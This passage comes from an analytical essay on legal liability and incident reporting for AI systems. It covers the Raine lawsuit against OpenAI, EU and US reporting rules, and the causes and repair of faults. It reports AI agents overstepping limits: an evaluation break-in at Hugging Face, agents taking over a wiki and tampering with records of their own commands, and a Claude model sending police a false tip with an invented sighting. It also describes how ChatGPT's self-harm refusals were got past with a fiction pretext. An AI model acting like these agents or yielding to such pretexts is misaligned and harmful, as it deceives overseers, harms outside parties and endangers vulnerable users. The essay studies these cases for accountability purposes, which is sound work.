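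The family also alleges that OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text and images for harmful content, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. If ChatGPT made exactly 100 referrals, each in reply to a different flagged message, then 277 flagged messages got no referral. Even if only the 181 messages that scored above 50% needed one, at least 81 went without. So neither OpenAI's figure of 100 nor the family's figure of 377 establishes whether the safeguards worked or how often they failed.

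According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems recorded these scores during the conversations. If discovery confirms this, the scores are evidence of what the company could have known at the time. The family also alleges that the tool scored his final photograph 0% for self-harm, which suggests that scoring each item separately can miss a danger that is obvious from the earlier conversation.

The misuse defence depends heavily on exchanges like one in March 2025. According to Adam's family, ChatGPT told him that it could help if his questions were for writing or world-building, and that he could also talk to it if he was asking for personal reasons. When he asked for more specific information, ChatGPT at first withheld it and offered crisis resources, but provided it after he said he was building a character.

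OpenAI can argue that Adam got past a refusal with a false statement, and the family can reply that ChatGPT itself had suggested it, after he had talked about suicide for months. The two sides agree on some facts. Adam's father told a reporter that he had seen helpline messages again and again in the chats, particularly when his son asked for specific information, according to the Oman Observer.

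The family alleges that Adam used no such pretext in his last conversation and that ChatGPT replied that it knew what he was asking. If so, a pretext in that conversation can't explain the reply, though earlier ones might still have influenced it through memory. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

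### Manipulation, drift and distress

Some users try to get past a safeguard, while others get the same harmful replies without trying because a long conversation has changed how the model responds. A person in distress may describe the danger openly and then hide it a moment later, out of shame or fear that someone will step in. Hiding it is deliberate, but common among the people the safeguards are supposed to protect.

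| Explanation | Signs in the log | What a replay should show |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate manipulation | The user rewords a refused request until one version works | The model refuses when the investigator removes the pretext |
| Ordinary use that drifts | No message looks like an attempt to get round a refusal, but the replies slowly change | The model refuses when the investigator removes the earlier conversation |
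| Distress | The user states the danger plainly, perhaps with some concealment | The model gives the harmful reply even with clear signs of danger in its context |

More than one explanation may apply to the same conversation. A replay can show whether the harmful reply depended on the user's steering, but not what the user intended. For the March exchange, an investigator would stop the conversation just before the excuse, replace the excuse with a plain request, and run the model many times with the same memory and history. If the harmful reply appeared about as often as with the excuse, the excuse was not the cause. If the model nearly always refused, the excuse mattered, and the investigator would next try it in a new conversation with no history. If the excuse worked only after months of chat, that would mean drift or memory had contributed too.

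The amount of steering by the user also matters. Fortune (2025) described a watchdog group's tests in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT usually warned them about risky activities, but gave detailed plans once they said the request was for a presentation or school project. The claim that the user caused the harm is weaker when one ordinary sentence gets past a safeguard than when it takes an elaborate trick and fifty attempts.

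The watchdog's tests can't show whether OpenAI knew that such steering was common when Adam died in April 2025, because the watchdog published them that August. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that OpenAI acknowledged, also in August, that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time" but didn't say when.

The family also cites test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing to give self-harm instructions in single-question tests, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The two tests may have used different questions, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. The family calls the long-conversation explanation a distraction and alleges that ChatGPT sometimes gave no warning even in a first exchange. Replaying those first exchanges would be a good way to test that explanation,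 because little earlier text could have affected the replies.

### Is foreseeable misuse a design fault?

The family argues that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT for its likely users, including teenagers in crisis who hide their intentions. They point out that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text outright, so OpenAI knew how to build a firm refusal. They also allege that OpenAI told ChatGPT in the Model Spec to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify theirs, which would mean that a user who gave a false reason was relying on the product's own rules.

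According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of OpenAI's safety team said before the lawsuit that the company had trained ChatGPT not to cut users off when they discussed suicide, because users find that jarring. This may be a sound policy, since a person who is cut off might not look for help elsewhere. But it shows that OpenAI had thought about these conversations in advance, which makes it harder to call them unforeseeable.

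The reply to the design argument is that no system can withstand every determined user. Suppose a model wrongly complies with 1% of harmful requests, and each attempt is independent. A user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Making the model refuse more often would lower that chance, but it would also turn away novelists, nurses and people who want to talk about how they feel.

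This is a good defence for a company whose safeguards fail only after many attempts or an unusual trick, but it is much weaker when a common excuse is enough to get past them. The same arithmetic also supports safeguards that monitor the whole conversation. If the system stopped the user after ten attempts, the chance of success would fall from 63% to about 10%, even if the model handled each request no better. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

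Someone who blames users can also be describing a fault in the product. When Elon Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant to user prompts, he was describing both what users asked for and how Grok responded.

### How courts decide what caused a harm

The plaintiffs in these cases rely on familiar law, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. A negligence claim depends on whether the company took reasonable care, while a strict liability claim depends on whether the product was defective, however careful the company was. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court set out the state's two tests for a defective design. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in a foreseeable way, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The Raines argue that GPT-4o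 fails both tests.

They also have to prove causation, meaning that a fault in the product led to the harmful replies and that those replies contributed to the death. Replays can provide evidence about the first point. They can't show what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had answered differently, so on the second point a jury would have to rely on his messages, his history and expert witnesses.

The but-for test is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. OpenAI's evidence about earlier risk factors suggests that Adam might have died anyway. But an earlier risk doesn't rule out a later cause. A person with a weak heart, for example, can still die of a wrong prescription.

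California juries normally decide whether the conduct was a "substantial factor", meaning that a reasonable person would think it contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. It need not be the only cause. In most cases the but-for test still applies, so conduct doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. The exception is for independent causes that were each enough to produce the harm, like the line in the pharmacy's system prompt and the wrong note in memory. A jury could count both as causes, even though neither would pass a strict but-for test.

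In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. The court then treats the misuse as the sole cause of the harm. If the misuse was foreseeable, a jury can still reduce the damages by the user's share of the fault. The word "unforeseeable" in OpenAI's answer is therefore very important. The answer also lists "unauthorized" use, but breaking the terms of use doesn't make a use unforeseeable, because a company has usually thought of the uses it forbids.

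Causation is also harder to prove in suicide cases, because courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court allowed a claim where the defendant had intended to cause serious mental distress and that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. The Raines now allege intentional misconduct, but intending to keep users engaged is different from intending to cause them serious distress.

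### Other cases about who is responsible

In an earlier case involving some of these questions, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in Florida in 2024. According to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, that product liability law did not cover services like its own, and that it had no relevant legal duty.

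In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the app's output was speech, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and she treated the app as a product. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, so the argument over whether a chatbot is a product may return in the California cases, according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, according to AI Productivity's *California Court Consolidates 12+ ChatGPT Harm and Suicide Lawsuits Against OpenAI*, so no jury decided what caused the death.

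The misuse defence is harder to apply when the person harmed was not the user. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports on a case in which ChatGPT allegedly played a role in a man killing his mother and then himself. Even if the son steered the chatbot, his mother took no part in those conversations. A federal judge refused to pause the case in April 2026.

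In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot an ordinary question about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

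The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. OpenAI makes an argument similar to Air Canada's when it cites a help page that tells users to verify ChatGPT's answers. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows that an integrator can be held responsible before anyone has found the technical cause. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need to know whether the model, its instructions or its source material caused the error.

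Governments have also begun to sue. Eight US states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California followed on 16 November with a suit over the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation rather than in public use. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. No outside user had steered the agents involved, so OpenAI can't easily blame one. It could still argue that it had no reason to expect so many supposedly isolated agents to find a way to work together. To rebut that, the state would need evidence of what OpenAI had seen in earlier tests.

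### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law is about to make such claims easier to prove. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover older ones. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, and some damage to property and data. Injured people have to prove a defect, the harm and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

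Suppose the pharmacy's assistant ran in the EU and its advice on painkillers injured a customer. Her only record would probably be the conversation. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

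She may still be unable to prove her case because the system is so complex. If that complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it, and the company can then try to rebut the presumption. She could therefore win compensation without establishing whether the weights, the saved note or the scaffolding had produced the wrong dose, though the engineers would still have to find the fault. The directive doesn't put a number on "likely", so national courts will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

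Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning or gain new features after release. So even though the assistant had worked properly on its first day, the pharmacy couldn't assume it was safe from claims.

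A court may reduce or remove the company's liability if the injured person was partly at fault. But foreseeable use includes some kinds of misuse, particularly by groups such as children. A third party's act doesn't reduce what the company owes the victim. If hidden instructions on a web page combined with a defect in the assistant to cause the injury, the pharmacy could not pay less by blaming whoever wrote the instructions.

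It is unclear whether the directive covers harm from what a chatbot tells someone. Its introductory text excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book. A court might treat a dangerous answer as information, or as a sign that the software was defective.

### What discovery adds and settlements leave unknown

In US lawsuits, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before trial, a process called discovery. A company writing a post-mortem chooses what to include. OpenAI, for example, left out of its report on the flattering update the finding about users returning daily, which reporters later learned from employees. In discovery, a plaintiff could ask for the test results and question those employees.

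In the Raine case, the most useful records would include the model version that answered Adam on each date, the memories it received, and any moderation scores recorded at the time. Training records could show whether OpenAI changed the model after it revised the Model Spec. The family alleges "on information and belief" that internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental-health crises after May 2024. Lawyers use this phrase for things they believe but can't yet prove. Discovery could confirm or refute the claim.

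Combining the cases could also help establish causation. The lawyers who asked the Superior Court of California to coordinate them expected terabytes of electronic data, and said the cases involved the same product and even the same version. If users who never gave a false reason received similar replies, manipulation would be a less likely explanation for the replies in general. But people usually sue after something has gone badly wrong, so the plaintiffs are not a random sample. To estimate how often such replies occurred, experts would also need other users' conversations, which raises serious privacy problems.

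Discovery also exposes the people who sue to requests for information. Futurism called some of OpenAI's requests to the Raine family "hair-raising", while OpenAI says it seeks only relevant information. Much of what the two sides exchange may stay confidential. Existing documents can't replace an experiment, so expert witnesses who want to replay the conversations would need access to the stored model.

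A settlement can end a case before any of this becomes public. Companies sometimes pay to avoid the cost or embarrassment of a trial they might have won, so a payment is poor evidence that their product caused the harm. The *Garcia* settlement didn't establish whether the model's training, the character the boy was talking to or the length of the conversations mattered most, so other integrators can't tell which of these to change.

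In March 2026, trials in New Mexico and California ended in verdicts that held social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). A verdict may not identify the faulty component, but trial witnesses usually testify in public, so engineers at other companies can learn from the evidence.

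## How reporting duties depend on the cause

Incident-reporting laws require a company to tell a public authority within days about serious harm involving its AI system, so that the authority can spot dangerous patterns early. Companies rarely know the cause that soon, and a court may take years to decide it. Some laws allow for this by requiring a report once a link to the system is likely, while others cover only incidents with particular causes.

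### When the EU's deadlines start

The European Union's main reporting rule is Article 73 of the AI Act. It applies to the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The act lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Ordinary customer-service chatbots and coding agents like Replit's are not on the list, so Article 73 would not cover most of the best-known failures of deployed AI.

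The pharmacy's assistant is a harder case because software that recommends a dose for a particular patient may count as a medical device. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only for violations of fundamental rights, and injuries are reported under the medical-device rules.

Another invented example fits the article better. A city's health service uses a support chatbot to decide which patients qualify for nursing visits at home after surgery. A software supplier built the chatbot on a large developer's model and sells it under the supplier's own name. The supplier is therefore the provider, and the city, which uses the system under its authority, is the deployer. The chatbot cancels a patient's visits, her wound becomes infected, and she has to go to hospital.

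The act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms. These are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The supplier has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the chatbot and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There is also an outer limit, which runs from the day the supplier becomes aware of the serious incident:

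- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days if someone has died, with a duty to report as soon as the supplier suspects a link
- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a breach that harms people across several EU countries

If time is short, the supplier can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

The required link is between the harm and the AI system as a whole, so the supplier doesn't need to know whether new weights, a stored note or its own prompt made the chatbot cancel the visits. But the 15-day outer limit is partly circular, because it starts when the supplier becomes aware of a serious incident, and an event counts as one only if the system led to the harm. A supplier that knows about the infection but sincerely blames the surgeon could argue that its 15 days have not begun.

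### What counts as a cause

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, an incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred without it. The cause can be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a medical image and a doctor who relies on that reading chooses the wrong treatment.

This test is hard to apply when a malfunction makes a common harm slightly more common. Suppose 2% of the city's patients normally go back to hospital within a month, and the figure rises to 3% after a fault makes the chatbot cancel too many visits. Among 1,000 patients there are now 30 admissions instead of 20. If the fault never prevents an admission, the chance that it caused any particular one is 10 in 30. The fault has put ten people in hospital, but without more information about each patient, we can't say that it probably caused any particular admission.

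The draft uses both "reasonably likely" and "more probable" in one sentence, leaving it unclear which standard applies. A 33% chance might meet the first standard, but it doesn't meet the second. Logs would help because they could show which of the 30 patients had lost visits they needed.

The cause matters most when the supplier blames a user. The draft limits reporting to cases where people used the system as intended or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". The supplier could therefore have no duty to report if a user manipulated the system in a sufficiently unusual way. The draft doesn't define "system-users", so the exclusion might also cover a mistake by the city's staff.

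In the Raine case, OpenAI makes a similar argument about unforeseeable misuse, but the family can demand documents and challenge that argument before a judge. Under Article 73, the supplier makes the first decision alone.

A system can also do harm while working exactly as its makers planned. Under the draft, a system malfunctions when it does not perform as intended or falls short of the performance stated in the technical documentation. If the chatbot cancels all visits after ten days because the supplier's prompt instructs it to, it has arguably not malfunctioned. The Commission probably wants a broader reading, since its examples include hiring and credit-scoring systems that produce unfair decisions without a technical breakdown.

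### Unfinished guidance and postponed rules

Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, and companies could comment until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission had apparently not published one by early December.

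Several passages of the draft end in bracketed dots where the Commission planned to add examples. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), reported broad industry criticism that the act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined. The draft was meant to address that criticism, but companies still can't rely on its answers.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU amended the act and postponed other rules for high-risk systems. For example, certain deployers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, a duty that begins on 2 December 2027 according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

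Companies probably won't have to file Article 73 reports until the high-risk rules take effect. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the act from the postponed duty, so it may technically already be in force, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in the same chapter as the postponed duty. Once the high-risk rules take effect, a company that fails to report could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, according to Latham & Watkins.

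### Who has to report

As the deployer, the city must immediately inform the provider (here, the supplier) when it identifies a serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which is the national regulator for product safety (Article 26). In the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the supplier doesn't answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the city. This helps when the supplier is slow or unwilling, but the city may know only that a patient is in hospital, while the supplier has the logs that could connect the admission with the chatbot.

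An organisation can also become the provider of a system that someone else built. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its assessment before sale, and it either affects compliance with the act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it normally has to cooperate with the new provider.

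Suppose the supplier had sold the chatbot only to answer questions about nursing visits, and the city had rewritten the prompt so that the chatbot decided who qualified. The city would probably have become the provider and would have to report the patient's injury. If the city had only made the replies friendlier, the supplier would still be the provider. An edit telling the chatbot to apply the eligibility rules more strictly would be harder to classify.

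The city takes on this role because it made the change, whether or not the change caused the injury. But the supplier may not learn of the change until somebody investigates the cause. Each organisation could spend the first days believing the other has to report.

### Reports about the underlying model

Article 73 doesn't apply to the model's developer, because the developer isn't the provider of the chatbot. Article 55 sets a separate rule for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are models capable enough to do damage on a large scale. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55(1)(c), which requires developers of these models to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office,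 the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

The act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, as the Commission acknowledges in its draft guidance. A model usually does harm only after an integrator has added a prompt, data and tools, and the definition does not specify how much the model must have contributed to the harm. The Commission refers developers to separate guidelines and to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which they can voluntarily follow to demonstrate compliance.

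The code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough for a first report. A later report must analyze the root cause, including the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that produced them and any failure of the safeguards.

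For the developer in the example, this would mean finding out what text the model received, including the supplier's prompt and the patient's stored notes. The supplier holds that information, and Article 73 doesn't require the supplier to tell the developer about the injury. National authorities could therefore receive several reports of a fault that affects many integrators before the developer suspects its model.

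### The Hugging Face break-in under EU law

The duty to report can depend on which model acted, as the Hugging Face break-in during an OpenAI evaluation shows. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of systems and models before they reach the market, and Article 55 covers models on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules, since the model was unreleased and the test was internal.

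There are two replies to this argument. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reported that the exemption's effect is unclear when a model escapes a supposedly closed test and reaches real systems. Second, one of the two models that OpenAI's agents ran on, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe, so its provider had reporting duties, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, pointed out.

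OpenAI held the other model, an internal research model, chiefly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. This was presumably the model that about 95% of the agents ran. On a narrow reading of the act, the duty to report might depend on the few agents running Sol. The same attack by the research model alone could do as much damage without creating a duty to report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

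OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, but by mid-September it had not filed a formal report about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation, and that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to fetch public information.

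News outlets disagree on whether the Commission received a report about another incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and exchanged messages in roughly 18,000 posts. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that the Commission had confirmed receiving one. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had not filed one. Both accounts seem to be based on the same Commission warning that reporting is "not just a tick-box", so one outlet may have misunderstood which incident the Commission was discussing.

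Nobody seems to have doubted that the agents on the wiki were OpenAI's, but it was unclear how serious the incident was, because the agents stole nothing and no one has shown measurable harm. The code has no obvious reporting deadline for a model that behaves in unintended ways but does no concrete damage. Euractiv also suggested that OpenAI might be reading the reporting duty narrowly, since the one incident it was known to have reported was the most serious.

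The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the tests in which the hacking happened.

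Uuk reports that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission can apparently obtain facts about an incident while lawyers argue over whether the company had to report it, but only after someone has made the incident known. Outside researchers discovered the activity on the wiki.

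### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, also covers unreleased models. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of their frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

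An integrator that hasn't trained such a model has no duty under the law. If a product switches among several models, the duty may depend on which one took the harmful step. If an agent like MJ Rathbun, which ran on several companies' models, caused a reportable harm, outsiders might be unable to tell which developer had to report it. Even with a log that names the model, they might not be able to tell whether its developer had a duty, because developers often don't publish how much computing power they used in training.

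Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm from a specified cause. An injury counts if it results from loss of control of a frontier model, or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. California excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

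If the chatbot had injured its patient in California because of a badly written prompt, the developer would probably have had nothing to report, because the model followed its instructions and nobody lost control of it or tampered with its weights.

The remaining category requires no injury and applies when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring it out, and it must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena of the research group LawAI applied these conditions to the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026.

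They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, METR found that some agents had tampered with records of their own commands, which made that condition easier to meet. The second condition was arguably met, because the evaluation was meant to bring out hacking skills in a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because the break-in caused limited financial damage and no injuries, and the law does not explain how to infer a future catastrophe from an incident of that size.

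Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company has to know a great deal about an incident before it can tell whether the law applies, when the purpose of a report is to supply that information. They propose requiring reports of events that reveal unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities or security failures, even if nobody has been hurt. If preparing a detailed report would get in the way of stopping the harm, the company could send a short notice first. The present laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, so a company could comply without explaining the cause.

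New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law more closely. The governor's office said companies must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. California allows 15 days, but New York's reporting period may start later if a company takes a long time to make that determination.

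### One injury traced to four causes

In the EU, the cause of the cancelled nursing visits could affect who has to report the injury. The table assumes that the high-risk rules are in force and that the developer's model is in the systemic-risk group. The city has to inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority once it identifies a serious incident, whatever the cause.

| What made the chatbot cancel the visits | Who else must report, and to whom | What is unclear |
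|---|---|---|
| A model update made it misread the eligibility rules | The supplier, to the market surveillance authority; perhaps the developer, to the AI Office | Whether one patient's injury counts as a serious incident for the model, and how the developer would hear of it |
| A stored note recorded that the patient lived with her daughter, a nurse, who had since moved out | The supplier, to the market surveillance authority | Whether using a note that was once accurate is a malfunction |
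| The prompt told it to cancel visits after ten days | The supplier, to the market surveillance authority; the city takes its place if it turned the chatbot to a high-risk purpose | Whether a chatbot that obeys its prompt has malfunctioned, and whether a smaller edit by the city is a substantial modification |
| The patient, who disliked the visits, posed as a nurse and reworded her request until the chatbot agreed | The supplier, if it could reasonably have foreseen this; otherwise perhaps nobody | Who decides what was foreseeable, and with what evidence |

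These explanations can overlap, and whether the incident is treated as reportable then depends on which one the supplier accepts. Suppose the old model had refused the patient's requests and the new one agreed after three attempts. The supplier could call this manipulation and decide that it had nothing to report. But replaying the requests on both models would show that the update had weakened a safeguard, which is a drop in performance. It is also fairly easy to foresee that a patient might reword a request three times.

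Memory could also obscure the cause if the patient had told the chatbot months earlier that she was a nurse. A supplier that read only the final conversation would probably report a model error. If it then found the stored claim, it might withdraw the report and attribute the harm to user manipulation, even though its own software had saved the claim without checking it.

### Reporting before the cause is known

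These uncertainties arguably should not delay a report. The words "directly or indirectly" cover long chains of events, and "reasonable likelihood" requires much less than proof. A supplier that knows its chatbot cancelled the visits shortly before the infection can report the injury and find out later whether the model, the note or the prompt was the cause. According to act legal, the Commission also makes clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though that statement concerned general-purpose models.

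This argument mostly works for the first three causes in the table. All three lie inside the system, so the supplier can identify a likely link to the chatbot without determining which one caused the harm. The draft guidance takes the same approach to critical infrastructure, where a company that can't tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible should still send an initial report.

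The argument is weaker when the user manipulated the chatbot, because that cause affects whether anyone has to report at all. "Reasonable likelihood" lowers the proof needed for a link between the chatbot and the injury, but it doesn't settle whether the patient's behaviour was foreseeable. A cautious supplier would report and mention its doubts, but one that expects a lawsuit might prefer to wait, since the patient's lawyers could use an early report as evidence that the supplier already suspected its product.

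The flexible words also don't help a company that hasn't noticed a link. When hospital admissions rise from 2% to 3%, each case would look like an ordinary complication of surgery, and the supplier would have no particular reason to suspect the chatbot. It would have to compare many patients to see a pattern. The 15 days start when the supplier becomes aware of a serious incident, so they may never start if it doesn't make that comparison.

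## How an unsettled cause delays correction

A company can report an injury before it knows the cause. Fixing the fault is harder, because each cause needs a different fix, and the company that learns of the harm may not be able to make the one required.

### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Repair | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Model change | Go back to the earlier model | The developer, or an integrator that can still select the old version |
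| Serving fault | Reverse the setting or send requests to healthy machines | Whoever hosts the model |
| Memory | Delete the bad note or turn memory off | The company that runs the memory, and sometimes the user |
| Faulty instructions | Edit the system prompt | The integrator |
| Too much access | Cut the agent's permissions | The integrator, or the owner of the tool or database |
| User manipulation | Restrict the account or strengthen the safeguard | The integrator for accounts, the developer for the model's refusals |

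Suppose a model update makes the pharmacy's assistant recommend doses that are too high, but the pharmacy blames its own system prompt. It adds a line telling the assistant never to give a dose. The bad replies stop, but the model still has the fault, and other integrators' customers may still be getting dangerous advice. The pharmacy thinks it has solved the problem, so it doesn't tell the developer. If an employee later removes the line, the bad replies return.

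Going back to an old model can hide a bad memory in the same way. In the pharmacy example, which uses invented figures, restoring the old model cut harmful replies from 20% to 2% with memory still on. An engineer seeing that drop might blame the new model and leave the note "takes a double dose" in place. The harm could then return with the next model that relies heavily on memory. If the pharmacy wrongly blames manipulation and suspends the account, the injured customer loses the service while other people keep getting the same replies.

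It also takes time to discover that a repair has failed. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful reply, and the pharmacy has 100 conversations a day. If the repair did nothing, the chance of seeing no harm in n conversations would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 conversations. The pharmacy would have to check every conversation for about 30 days and find no harmful reply before it could be fairly sure that the repair had done anything. Replaying the original conversation is much faster if the harm recurs in many of the replays.

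### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on 9 October 2026. It describes actions Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal work, not in products used by the public. Some models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that normally required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Others submitted sensitive forms.

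In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to generate example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description.

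*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. The police then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. They called the delay of roughly two months "unacceptable". Anthropic's notice reached them 81 days after the tip.

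Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. In another such case from the report, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website. Hoefer writes that it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, and that the department processed none of them. If somebody had noticed the May applications in time, Anthropic could have prevented the ones in August.

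Persistence explains the false tip less well, because the model had chosen that task itself. The instructions may have contributed. According to Bot Mutiny, they banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but they "did not rule out form submissions". A line forbidding form submissions might have prevented the tip. But the model also invented a sighting unprompted, and a different model might not have. Running several models on a copy of the page, with and without the extra line, would help separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model.

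Anthropic acted on both. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and said it was changing its training.

### Noticing, diagnosing and telling others

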